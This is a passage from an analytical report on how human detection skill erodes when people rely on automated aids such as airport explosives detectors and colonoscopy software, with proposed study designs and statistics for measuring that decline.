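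The tests matter because an operator might spend all 60 hours in a quiet control room where nothing goes wrong. Those hours should help the operator stay familiar with the plant, but they give no practice at recognising a rare fault. The simulated events provide some of that practice, although operators who know they are being tested will watch more closely than usual.

US rules also require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Haslbeck and Hoermann's long-haul pilots landed more than often enough to meet that minimum, yet they flew less accurately than the short-haul pilots. A minimum can therefore keep people qualified without keeping their skills at their best.

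Similar proposals exist for people who oversee AI. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations that use AI agents to rotate the people who supervise them, train those people to recognise fatigue, and preserve their knowledge of the underlying work. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing the reactor rules' regular practice, periodic tests and supervised return, but basing the minimum amount of practice on how many errors people must be able to catch unaided. At an airport, each screener might search a certain number of bags a month with the detector off, and anyone who failed an unaided test would work under supervision for a while. To set the number of bags, the airport would have to find out how quickly its own screeners get worse without practice.

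## Whether one person's attention erodes in the same way

A person working with an automated aid can come to resemble an organisation that has lost the ability to check its automation, but there is little evidence that the same process is the cause. In an organisation, checking is less useful while the automation works, so managers cut practice. The loss of skill is hard to notice while results stay good, and rebuilding the skill takes time. The table shows what each step would look like in one person.

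| Step | In an organisation | In one person | Evidence for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking pays off less | Staff catch few errors that the checker missed | A careful look at an unmarked bag rarely finds anything | Direct evidence that people look less, mixed evidence that the payoff is why |
| Practice falls | Managers cut unaided work | The person searches less in the same working hours | Direct for calculation, indirect for searching |
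| Good results hide the loss | The combined error count stays low | The person judges their own skill by aided results | Indirect |
| Recovery takes time | New or retrained staff need months | The person needs a spell of unaided searching | Missing for rare signals |

### Less reason to look

Suppose a careful look at a bag with a threat is 20 percentage points more likely to catch it than a quick look. If 1,000 bags contain 20 threats, looking carefully at all of them catches four more threats than looking quickly. The detector from the earlier example flags 16 of the threats and leaves the other four among 935 bags without an alarm. Looking carefully at those 935 bags catches 0.8 more threats, which is a fifth of the benefit for nearly as much work.

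People look less when there is rarely anything to find. Wolfe's volunteers gave up searching sooner when targets were rare, and Avril's participants looked less and less at automation that never failed.

But people don't seem to weigh the benefit of checking as the organisation in Gan and Gan's model does. In the 1993 flight experiment, people caught a smaller share of failures when the automation was consistently poor than when its reliability alternated, even though the poor automation failed more often, giving them more reason to check.

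People may also misjudge the benefit of help. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants used AI on simple tasks more than people generally predicted, and overestimated how much time and effort it would save. Using it made the misjudgements worse and further use more likely. Screeners who made the same mistake would reduce their searching more than the benefit justifies. This evidence is indirect because people decide to open a chatbot, whereas a screener can search less of an image without deciding to.

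### Working all day without practising

A manager who cuts training can see the cut in the budget, but a screener who searches less still works the same hours and handles the same number of bags. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, point out that people can stop using part of a skill while still doing the task. A surgeon with an AI assistant might operate every day but rarely have to choose a technique or navigate complicated anatomy alone.

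The best causal evidence for this step comes from Volz's flight-planning students, who lost twice as many points if they had used only the app. But the app did the whole calculation for them, while a detector usually leaves the screener looking at images. Troya's eye-tracking suggests that people search less with the software on, but nobody seems to have checked whether those who searched least with it did worst without it. Gan and Gan accept that none of the evidence they collected isolates the effect of a change in practice on later unaided detection. The Polish endoscopists' results don't isolate that effect either, because the endoscopists may have done about as much unaided searching as before.

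### Decay without awareness

Macnamara and colleagues make the best case that people can lose a skill without noticing. Someone who stops doing a job knows they are out of practice, but someone who does it every day with AI keeps getting good results and has no obvious reason to doubt their ability. A radiologist using AI might keep reporting scans accurately while getting worse at spotting subtle abnormalities. Macnamara and colleagues expect AI to damage skills more than older automation did, because it takes over recognising and judging, and cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones.

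The argument is coherent but theoretical. In 2024 they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skill, and Sánchez's later search found direct evidence among clinicians in just one study, the Polish one. They also rely on Casner's study of pilots and list recognising instrument failures among the skills that had declined, although the pilots noticed nearly all of the failures.

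There is some evidence that good results with an aid can mislead people about their own performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, in which a total of 698 people solved logic problems like those in the US law school admission test, with or without a language model. In the first, the model raised scores by about 3 points, but people using it overestimated their performance by about 4 points. However, they were judging their aided scores, not how well they would do alone.

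Airline pilots, including some who had stopped flying for months, also overestimated their skills. That counts a little against Macnamara's contrast, since pilots who have been away should know they are out of practice.

The contrast is also less sharp for rare signals than for surgery, because people who watch for rare signals seldom learn what they missed. An endoscopist who overlooks a growth usually doesn't find out, with or without AI. The software may even reveal some misses by drawing a box around a growth the doctor has just passed over. So an aid can hide a gradual decline and still show people individual mistakes.

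### Recovery when the aid goes off

In individuals, fast recovery is much better documented than slow recovery. Mine-detector operators returned to near full performance after a refresher, and Wolfe's volunteers changed their criterion within a few hundred bags. But neither group had spent a year working beside an aid.

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, note that early studies of AI use don't establish a persistent decline after the help ends. Nobody seems to have tracked how well individuals detect rare signals, case by case, from the moment the aid was switched off. The Norwegian colonoscopy averages could hide a poor first week without the aid.

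Recovery could also be slow without any loss of skill, if the person has learned to look in the wrong places and keeps doing so.

### Searching where the targets used to be

Psychologists study such habits of attention with a task called probability cueing. People look for a tilted letter T among Ls and report which way it points. Without telling them, the researchers put the T in one quarter of the screen on half of the trials, and people gradually get faster at finding it there. The researchers then put the T in each quarter equally often and check whether people still favour the old one.

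The psychologist Yuhong Jiang and colleagues found that the attentional bias persisted, in several experiments with no measurable decline over the remaining trials. They proposed that people had gradually learned an attentional habit, which then operated automatically and without awareness.

Giménez-Fernández, Luque and colleagues (2021), in *Is probabilistic cuing of visual search an inflexible attentional habit?*, pooled 42 studies of this kind. People found targets in the favoured quarter about 136 milliseconds faster while targets were concentrated there, and about 79 milliseconds faster once they were evenly spread. The first stage averaged 377 trials and the second 202. The preference therefore faded by around 40% but outlasted the conditions that had produced it by a couple of hundred trials. (Journals may have favoured positive results. Of four corrections for this, one leaves the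 remaining preference too small to distinguish from zero, and the other three don't.)

Giménez-Fernández and colleagues doubt that this is a habit in the strict sense. Participants often know where the targets have been appearing and notice when that changes. Keeping the preference is also fairly sensible. With average numbers of trials, the favoured quarter has held about 41% of all targets by the end of the experiment, and each of the others about 20%. Nobody has told participants the odds have changed, and they lose little by looking there first.

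In the second experiment of *Statistical learning of target location guides attention proactively* (Golan, Ramgir and Lamy, 2025), 42 students searched for a circle among ovals. The circle appeared in one of the five positions 60% of the time. An experimenter then told the students in person about this pattern and said that it would stop. On half of the later trials, an arrow showed them where to look first. On the other half they could look where they liked, and they still found the circle 127 milliseconds faster in the previously frequent position than in the others, compared with 316 milliseconds faster before the announcement.

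The preference also carried over to a different task. On some trials, letters appeared for a tenth of a second and students reported any they had seen. Without an arrow, 27% of the letters they got right came from the old position, compared with an average of 18% from each of the others. When an arrow directed them to a different position, 13% still came from the old one, compared with 9% for the remaining positions. This second difference is less certain than it looks, because the published test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.06 in an ordinary two-sided test.

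Golan and colleagues conclude that attention goes to the old position in advance and without a decision. Their results make a deliberate strategy unlikely, since the students knew that favoring that position no longer helped. But the preference shrank by more than half after the change, so their description of it as "largely inflexible" seems too strong.

A habit formed over a year of work might last longer than one formed in under an hour. Buser's screeners each looked at up to 13,000 images in about four months, far more than the few hundred trials in these experiments. *Attentional bias reinforces inhibition of return* (Knight, Smith and Ellison, 2019) gives the longest duration cited here. In earlier work, the same researchers had trained healthy volunteers to favour the colour green. The preference lasted at least two weeks and made the volunteers worse at noticing changes, even when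 colour was irrelevant.

Something similar might happen at an airport. If an explosives detector mostly puts its frames around dense material in the middle of bags, a screener may learn to look there first and keep doing so when the detector is off. In a typical cueing experiment, every display contains a target, so people who start in the wrong place still find it a moment later. But a screener can decide that a bag is clear before checking its edge, and miss a knife there.

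These experiments didn't involve an automated aid, so they show that people learn where to look, but not that they learn to wait for an alarm. Whether a habit persists may also depend on whether people know that conditions have changed. Golan and colleagues point to an earlier study by Jiang's team, in which the preference did not carry over to a new task that participants knew was different. In Golan and colleagues' own experiments, people couldn't tell which task was coming next. So screeners might adjust quickly when a supervisor announces that the detector is down, but much more slowly when it fails unnoticed.

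### Giving up sooner without help

An aid could also make people try less hard after it is gone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants answered a series of questions with an AI chatbot, and others answered the same questions alone. The chatbot had each question and its solution in advance, so typing "answer?" was enough to get a correct reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more questions to answer unaided.

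| Questions | Participants in the analysis | Solved after AI | Solved without earlier AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had just used AI solved fewer questions in all three experiments. They also skipped more, although not significantly more in the second experiment. Wrong answers carried no penalty and right ones earned nothing extra, so skipping is a reasonable measure of unwillingness to try.

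The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone and only 6 of the 191 with the chatbot. The second experiment screened people beforehand with an unaided test, and the gap in solve rates between the groups fell from 17 percentage points to 6.

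Skipped questions explain less than half of that smaller gap. On the questions they attempted, people who had used AI were right about 79% of the time, and those who had not were right about 83% of the time. The people without AI had also just worked through eleven problems by themselves, so part of the difference may come from that practice rather than from a loss of ability or willingness among the AI users.

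Later performance seemed to depend on how people used the chatbot. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the questions. Those who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same share as people who had worked alone. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but people chose their own approach, so those who asked for hints may simply have been more motivated.

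Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's idea of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder and makes it more tempting to ask for help again. Similarly, after months of immediate alarms, a screener may feel that ten seconds is a long time to search a bag.

Solving problems differs from vigilance, though. A person working on a fraction problem knows that it has an answer, and knows when they have given up. A screener who stops searching too early says "clear", which is the right response to nearly every bag, so neither the screener nor a supervisor can usually tell that the search was too short. Fraction problems also take several steps of reasoning, while spotting a knife may take only a glance in the right direction, and nobody in these experiments had to wait for something rare.

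The experiments are good evidence that about ten minutes of help can reduce effort or performance immediately afterwards. The Polish team proposed that their endoscopists had undergone this kind of change. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the reduction lasts for an hour, let alone until the next shift.

### Moving attention, or learning from the aid

Endoscopists may detect fewer growths without software because they have shifted their attention to doing other parts of the examination better. In their letter about the Polish study, van de Sande and colleagues argue that an endoscopist with reliable software can spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining, telling dangerous growths from harmless ones and deciding what to do next. The software can't mark a growth behind a fold, so a doctor who uses the freed attention to look there may benefit the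 patient overall, even if the doctor's unaided detection declines.

They go too far in saying that the Polish study shows this is already happening, since it didn't record where the doctors looked. One of its results also counts against them. If the doctors had been exposing more of the bowel, they should have found adenomas in more patients with the software on than they had in the autumn without it, but they found them in fewer. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in their own letter, suggested less flatteringly that doctors look for the software's markings instead of polyps. Both interpretations depend on doctors searching less closely, but they differ on what happens to the attention this frees.

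People may also learn from the aid. An endoscopist normally gets no feedback on a growth they overlook. When the software draws a box around it, the doctor immediately sees the kind of growth they tend to miss, and a busy doctor could get this feedback hundreds of times a year. Planted threats train baggage screeners in much the same way.

The improvement among high detectors in Japan fits this account, though they might have improved anyway. The Norwegian results are harder to reconcile with it, because the inexperienced doctors there had the most to learn but kept almost none of their gain after the software was removed. Perhaps a box is more like the answers that Liu's participants copied than like a hint.

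Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) examined this question in *Upskilling or deskilling?* by having eight radiology residents score lung damage on 150 chest X-rays with no AI, with AI on request and with AI built in. Grading damage in patients known to have COVID-19 is quite different from noticing an unexpected abnormality.

The same aid could improve one of a person's skills and weaken another. A doctor might learn from the boxes what flat growths look like but also stop searching the edges of the picture. The adenoma detection rate would combine the two effects.

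### Where the comparison breaks down

A person who stops practising usually keeps some benefit from earlier practice, whereas an organisation can lose people for good. Gan and Gan treat capability as a single amount, the sum of what survives from before and what new practice and training add. Suppose a recruit and a veteran screener both catch 60% of threats with the detector off, but the veteran used to catch 90%. In the model, they would have the same capability. But people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so the veteran might be back at 90% within days, while the recruit might need months. If the veteran resigns, the airport loses that advantage, even if nobody who stays has forgotten anything.

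Organisations also choose how much to train, even if some, like the accounting firm, don't foresee what they will lose, whereas people rarely decide to look less. Golan's students kept favouring a position after hearing that it no longer mattered. Better information about the consequences of errors might therefore persuade a manager to restore training but do little to change where a screener looks. A short period of practice with frequent targets and feedback seems more promising for the screener.

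### What would show a shared mechanism

In the organisational argument, a better checker weakens the fallback because people get less practice. If individuals became worse at unaided detection after years with an aid, the outcome would be similar, but it wouldn't show that the cause was too. To show that, researchers would have to find that a better aid makes people search less, that searching less later makes them worse at detection, and that they remain worse when they know the aid is off and have good reason to look.

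Suppose an airport randomly assigns screeners to work with a good detector or a mediocre one for a year. Half of each group can search as they like, and the other half must search every bag fully before they see whether the detector raised an alarm. The airport then tests everyone with the detector off. The table gives invented hit rates for two possible outcomes and assumes the same false-alarm rate in every group.

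| Group | If lost practice is the cause | If something else is |
|---|---|---|
| Good detector, free to search less | 70% | 70% |
| Mediocre detector, free to search less | 80% | 80% |
| Good detector, full search required | 85% | 70% |
| Mediocre detector, full search required | 85% | 80% |

In the middle column, the good detector does harm only when it leads people to search less, as expected from the organisational argument. In the right-hand column, it does the same harm even to people who kept searching, so something else must be the cause, perhaps a habit of waiting for the alarm. The airport would need to track eye movements to check that people really made the required searches, because Du-Crow's volunteers covered less of an image when they knew that marks would follow. It would also need to measure how quickly the loss went away. If it went away within a few dozen bags, a habit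 or a stricter criterion would explain it better than lost skill.

Even the pattern in the middle column would not show why people had searched less. An organisation in Gan and Gan's model cuts practice because it is no longer worthwhile. The airport could test whether individuals do the same by rewarding some screeners for each threat they find that the detector missed. If those screeners searched more and kept their skill, that would suggest that people, like organisations in the model, lose skill because practice has stopped being worthwhile. If the reward did not change how they searched, people and organisations would both be losing skill through lack of practice, but they would be practising less for different reasons.

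## How the erosion could be measured

To find out whether an aid has weakened people's own detection, researchers need to test them without the aid before it is introduced, at intervals while they work with it, and after they return to searching unaided. They also need a comparison group of similar people who never had the aid. No published study seems to have done all of this. The Polish colonoscopy study and the Norwegian one both lacked a comparison group and did not count false alarms, and only the Norwegian one included a retest.

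An airport would be an easier place to start than a hospital, because a tester can show every screener the same images and knows which ones contain a threat.

### A year with and without the detector

Suppose an airport is about to install a detector, and 90 screeners agree to take part in a study. The airport first tests them all twice, so that they are used to the format by the second test. It then randomly assigns 30 to use the detector on every shift for a year, 30 to use it on half their shifts, and 30 to carry on without it. Every three months, they all search a new set of images at the start of a shift, knowing that the detector is off. The tester records both misses and false alarms. After the year, everyone works without the detector and takes the test again after a day, a week, a month and three months.

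If lack of practice causes the loss, the half-shift group should lose less skill than the full-time users, because they still get half the practice. If they decline as much, a habit picked up from the detector becomes a better explanation. The images have to be new because people remember old ones, as the sonar trainees did. Gan and Gan add that the test should resemble the cases people would face in a real failure. If a detector fails because smugglers have found a new way to hide explosives, the screeners will have to find threats they have never seen.

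In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) proposes a similar protocol for people who use AI to check online claims, and separates two effects that are easy to confuse. These invented hit rates show the difference, assuming equal false-alarm rates.

| Group | Unaided, before | Unaided, after a year | With the detector, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on every shift | 80% | 70% | 95% |
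| No detector | 80% | 84% | 96% |

The first group does 25 percentage points worse with the detector switched off. Trattner calls this drop the tool-removal cost and warns that, despite the name, it does not measure lost skill. The second group also does worse without the detector, by 12 points, although its screeners have improved. The effect of the year's work is the 14-point difference between the groups' unaided results. Of those 14 points, 10 are the first group's decline and 4 are an improvement it missed.

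The tests are a problem because they provide practice, as repeated tests did in the grenade study. Trattner wants studies to account for this kind of learning. The airport could do so by testing ten screeners in each group only at the start and end of the year. If those screeners score lower at the end than colleagues who took every test, the tests have been preserving some of the skill whose loss the airport wanted to measure.

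Few employers will let researchers decide who gets a tool for a whole year. Gan and Gan suggest giving it to teams in random order, so that at any time some have had it longer than others. This is more practical, but the comparison weakens over time because every team eventually gets the tool. An airport that equipped its last team after six months would have no unaided group for comparison at one year.

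### What fast and slow recovery would mean

If hits return to their old level within a few hundred bags, a stricter criterion or less effort most likely caused the drop, since Wolfe's volunteers adjusted about that quickly. But fast recovery doesn't rule out lost skill, because experienced people relearn quickly, as the mine-detector operators in Afghanistan did.

To separate these explanations, the airport could split the screeners into two groups on their first day back. It could offer one half a bonus for good performance, with a penalty for false alarms, but no practice or feedback, and have the other half search 200 practice images with feedback. If the bonus alone restores detection, the screeners still had the skill but had stopped using it fully. If only the practice helps, they had either forgotten something or lost track of how much evidence to require before raising an alarm, and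 the false-alarm rate should help distinguish the two.

Recovery that takes weeks or months fits a loss of perceptual skill better, but it could also mean that people have learned to look in the wrong places, like Golan's students. To check, a tester could circle one region on some of the images. The region would sometimes contain a knife and sometimes something harmless. Screeners who judge the circled regions as well as they used to, but miss knives elsewhere, are searching poorly. Those who also do worse on the circled regions are either worse at recognising knives or need more evidence before reporting one.

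A tester also has to analyze the first part of each test separately, because a test of 200 images, half of them with threats, is enough to loosen a screener's strict criterion before it ends. One screener's first 50 images contain too few threats to be informative, but pooling the first 50 from 30 screeners gives about 750 threats.

### How much skill survives each month

Gan and Gan's method turns repeated test scores into a rate of loss. They measure a person's capability as unaided d′ squared, minus the d′ squared of people without the specialist training. If untrained people have a d′ of 0.5, a screener with a d′ of 2.12 has a capability of 4.49 − 0.25, or 4.24. They assume that capability changes like this:

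y(t+1) = q y(t) + u(t)

Here y(t) is capability in one period, q is the share that survives to the next, and u(t) is what practice and training add in between. Suppose the screener's d′ falls to 1.64 after a year without practice. Capability is then 2.44, about 58% of the original 4.24, which means 95.5% survived each month. To stay at 4.24, the screener would have needed practice that added about 0.19 each month.

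Real screeners get some practice, so researchers have to estimate q and the value of practice together. They use many people's scores to work out how well a person's previous score and the amount they have practised since predict their next score. This requires records of how much unaided searching each person did, which a job title or course certificate doesn't show.

Noisy scores make q look too low. Some people with high first scores were lucky, and luck doesn't carry over, so they do worse next time even if they have forgotten nothing, while people who were unlucky do better. The first score therefore predicts the second less well than true capability would. With 100 threats and 100 clean images, the standard error of this screener's capability is about 0.9. If the real differences between screeners are about as large as that error, a true q of 0.9 will come out at about 0.45.

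Researchers can correct for noise in the first test by splitting it into two halves and scoring them separately. They then measure how well half A predicts scores on the later test and on half B. In this example, an extra point on half A goes with about 0.30 more points on the later test and 0.33 more on half B. Noise in half A weakens both relationships by the same proportion, so dividing 0.30 by 0.33 cancels its effect and gives about 0.9.

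With this method, as with d′, lapses of attention can look like lost capability. It also needs random assignment, because if keen screeners volunteer for extra practice, researchers may credit the practice with what is due to their keenness. But it gives a number that an airport could use to decide how much practice its staff need, which the published decay rates for other tasks can't provide.

The same tests can also reveal whether people use the detector badly. Because squared d′ values add up in Gan and Gan's model, a screener with a d′ of 1.64 and a detector with a d′ of 2.5 should together reach about 3.0. If they reach only 2.6, the screener may be deferring to the detector, or the two may be picking up the same clues. (A detector that only gives an alarm or no alarm also passes on less than it could, so some shortfall is normal.)

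### When d′ itself misleads

The formula for d′ relies on the two bell curves being equally wide. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reviews several studies in which X-ray search broke that assumption, because the curve for threats was wider. Buser prefers a related measure:

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s z(false-alarm rate)]

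The slope s is the spread of the evidence for harmless bags divided by the spread for threats. Recent X-ray studies support a value of about 0.6. When s is 1, dₐ equals d′.

The choice between d′ and dₐ matters for measuring erosion. Suppose a screener starts with 80% hits and 10% false alarms, then becomes stricter without losing skill, and hits drop to 64%. With a slope of 0.6, false alarms would drop to about 1.8%. The dₐ value correctly stays at 1.95, but d′ rises from 2.12 to about 2.45. If the screener had also lost some skill, the rise in d′ could hide it. An airport should therefore estimate the slope for its own images, for example by asking screeners how confident they are in each answer.

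### How many images and how many people

One person's test result is too noisy to detect a moderate decline. The variance of a measured d′ is approximately

H(1 − H) / (n₁ φ(H)²) + F(1 − F) / (n₀ φ(F)²)

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of threats and clean images, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the position matching each rate. For 80% hits and 10% false alarms, with 100 images of each kind, the standard error is 0.22. If hits later fall to 64%, it is 0.21. The standard error of the difference between the two tests is then 0.31.

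The table shows how well different tests would detect that fall in d′, from 2.12 to 1.64. Researchers usually call a change real only if it is at least about two standard errors from zero. For a study to have a good chance of getting such a result, the expected change must be nearly three standard errors.

| Test | Standard error of the fall | Fall, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| One person, 100 threats and 100 clean images | 0.31 | 1.6 |
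| One person, 100 threats and 400 clean images | 0.23 | 2.1 |
| Ten similar people, 100 of each | 0.10 | 4.9 |
| Ten similar people compared with ten others | 0.14 | 3.5 |

Adding clean images reduces the uncertainty, much of which comes from false alarms being rare. Clean images are also easy to get, and adding them makes the test a little more like real work.

The lower rows assume that everyone declines by the same amount, which is optimistic. If the true declines and the changes in the comparison group both have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average decline is only about 2.1 standard errors with ten people in each group, and about 3.7 with 30, as in the airport study. Even with 30, a decline half as large would be easy to miss.

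Counting natural cases is much less efficient. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, Pedersen and colleagues asked each doctor for at least 100 examinations per phase. At a polyp detection rate of 30%, one doctor's rate would have to change by about 13 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Their count of which doctors improved and which declined therefore means very little. A single doctor would need more than 900 examinations in each phase for a fall like the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%, to be three standard errors from zero.

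### Threats planted in real bags

Many airports could get the data from threat image projection, a system they already use to insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

They first found that it took about 100 planted threats to tell good screeners from weak ones with a reliability of 0.7. At that level, 70% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people, which is adequate for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for extra training, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took between 159 and 324 planted threats.

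The required number grew over the four years because the average hit rate rose above 90% and left little room for differences. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to know the pictures, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. Growing familiarity with the pictures could hide a real decline in skill.

The scores partly predict how well screeners detect real threats. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners caught 79% of the items in the 1,184 tests analysed. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had a little under 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which for an average screener would mean catching about 85% instead of 79%. Buser and colleagues conclude that airports can use planted threats to compare detection over time, but shouldn't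 expect someone who catches 90% of them to catch 90% of real ones. An earlier study they cite found that screeners thought about a third of planted images looked unrealistic.

The average screener saw 345 planted threats every six months, which would be enough to reveal a fall in one person's detection rate from 90% to 80%, a difference of more than three standard errors. But the system did not record proper false alarms, which are also missing from Latscha's data. Some systems can insert a complete stored image of a bag, with or without a threat, which would solve that problem.

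None of the machines in the study had automated explosives detection, so these scores reflect unaided searching. If an airport planted threats while a detector was running, the hit rate would depend partly on the officers' complacency. Under alarm-only screening, officers would not see a planted threat unless it set off an alarm. To measure unaided detection, the airport would have to plant threats while the detector was off.

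### Tests that improve the performance they measure

Planting threats also makes threats more common, which counteracts the prevalence effect. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, airports use the system partly to raise the share of bags with a target and partly to give screeners feedback they would otherwise lack. Both help security, but they make it harder to measure how screeners would perform without them.

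In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) measured how much planted targets improve detection. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target, detection in the ordinary displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Another experiment suggested that the students did better because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback on the extra displays.

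The benefit was mostly limited to targets like the planted ones. In another experiment, when the extra displays contained only one of the two targets, students got no better at finding the other. An airport that plants mostly bombs could therefore find that its screeners are still good at spotting bombs while they get worse at spotting knives. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, about 60% of the stored pictures were bombs. A fair test should include some kinds of threats that the airport has not been planting.

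A comparison group only partly solves this. Suppose that in ordinary work, screeners who have used a detector for a year would miss 30% of threats with it switched off, and those who haven't used one would miss 20%. If planted threats make everyone more alert, those rates might fall to 22% and 18%. The test would then show a gap of 4 percentage points instead of 10, because the screeners who had relaxed most had the most room to improve.

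Feedback during a test can also distort the result. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes a mock mammography task in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too willing to report a cancer. Testers should wait until the end of the test to give feedback.

People also try harder when they know someone is checking. Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, had students search for tools among everyday objects, once while being videotaped and once not. When 2% of the displays had a tool, the students missed 30.7% of the tools with the cameras and 33.4% without. Miyazaki attributes the difference to a looser criterion for reporting a tool. But the change in criterion was barely significant and the change in sensitivity (d′) narrowly missed significance, so the experiment does little to separate the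 two explanations.

The effect may be much larger among doctors. *Measuring the Observer (Hawthorne) Effect on Adenoma Detection Rates* (Taghiakbari, Coman et al., 2023) compared 327 colonoscopies that a research assistant watched and filmed with 360 that nobody observed. Doctors found adenomas in 39.4% of the observed patients and 28.3% of the others. That gap is almost twice the fall in the Polish study, though some of it may have other causes because the patients weren't assigned at random. If observation can raise detection that much, a doctor who has become careless could easily pass an announced test.

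Announced tests show what people can do when they try, while unannounced tests show what they normally do. A decline in announced tests is therefore stronger evidence of lost skill than a decline in everyday work. An airport could use both kinds, and if screeners do well in announced tests but badly in unannounced ones, it should look at their effort and habits before paying for retraining.

### What eye tracking can add

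Eye tracking can show why someone missed a target. In the experiment with 32 students, Becker and colleagues separated targets the student never looked at from those the student looked at but didn't report. The extra displays reduced the first kind of miss from 17.8% of targets to 12.5% and made no significant difference to the second. If screeners who had used a detector for a year made more misses of the first kind, their way of searching would have changed. More of the second kind would suggest that they had become worse at recognising threats, or stricter about what they report.

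But a person can look at something without taking it in. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe a simulator experiment with 20 Boeing 747 pilots. The researchers had put the autopilot in a mode that would stop the aircraft from starting its descent on time. Only four pilots made sure the autopilot was in the right mode. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the display that showed the wrong mode and done nothing. They may not have registered what it showed, or they may not have understood what it meant.

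Gaze is an imperfect measure of monitoring. A pilot's mind can wander while their eyes stay on the display, or they may be looking at one thing and listening to another. People also notice movement at the edge of their vision without looking directly at it. A short glance is ambiguous too, since experts may need less time than beginners to read an instrument.

Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with other measures. The best evidence is whether the pilot takes the right action, because that normally requires noticing and understanding the problem. A tester can also briefly hide the display and ask for the current speed, or ask afterwards how each autopilot mode works. Together, these measures can distinguish a pilot who looked at the display but can't explain the mode, and so needs teaching, from one who knows the mode but never looked.

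Baggage screening has a simpler display, but eye movements there also depend on how common threats are. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Researchers comparing eye movements before and after a year with a detector must therefore keep the share of threats the same in both tests.

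### Spotting a decline as it happens

Tests every three months can miss a decline for weeks. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, warn that pooling surgeons' results over a long period makes it slower to discover that one has got worse, and they recommend a cumulative-sum chart. The Japanese colonoscopy team used a chart of this type to look back over three years, but a hospital or airport can also update one after every case.

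*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* sets out the version for spotting a decline. It keeps a running score that goes up after a bad result, down after a good one, and never below zero. The user picks an acceptable miss rate and a worrying one. If these are 20% and 36%, each miss adds ln(0.36/0.20), or 0.59, and each hit subtracts 0.22. The chart gives a signal when the score passes a chosen limit. The table gives rough figures for two limits.

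| Limit | Planted threats before it flags a real fall | Planted threats between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 35 | about 400 |
| 5 | about 65 | about 3,500 |

At the rate in Buser's study, a screener sees 35 planted threats in less than three weeks and 65 in about five. The lower limit is faster, but among 100 screeners it would produce around 14 false alarms a month, compared with one or two for the higher limit. If an airport retrained everyone with a signal, it would waste a lot of time, and its screeners would soon stop taking the chart seriously. It would be better to call in anyone with a signal for a full unaided test.

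The chart can't show anything that its data miss, so it should use only unaided results, and the airport would need a second chart for false alarms. In medicine, the chart should also adjust for the difficulty of each case, or a doctor who takes on harder patients will seem to be losing skill.

### Switching the aid off on a schedule

*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends that doctors have periodic "AI-off" practice to preserve their independent reasoning. These sessions could also serve as tests, provided someone else chooses when they happen, so that doctors can't save them for easy patients.

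In colonoscopy, the software could keep running during these sessions without showing its boxes to the doctor. A colleague could watch the boxes and, before the examination ended, point out anything the doctor had missed. The patient would lose little, and the clinic would learn what share of the growths marked by the software the doctor had found unaided. Unlike the adenoma detection rate, that share would not depend on how many patients have adenomas. But it would not count growths that the camera never reached, and the doctor would probably be more careful with a colleague watching.

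Sessions with the aid off give screeners useful practice, but that practice also prevents the decline the sessions are meant to detect. If screeners spend one shift a month without the detector and show no loss after a year, the airport still won't know what would have happened without those shifts. It could find out by randomly assigning screeners to work a shift without the detector every month, every three months or only at the end of the year. The longest gap without a drop in detection would show how often the airport needs to pay for unaided practice.
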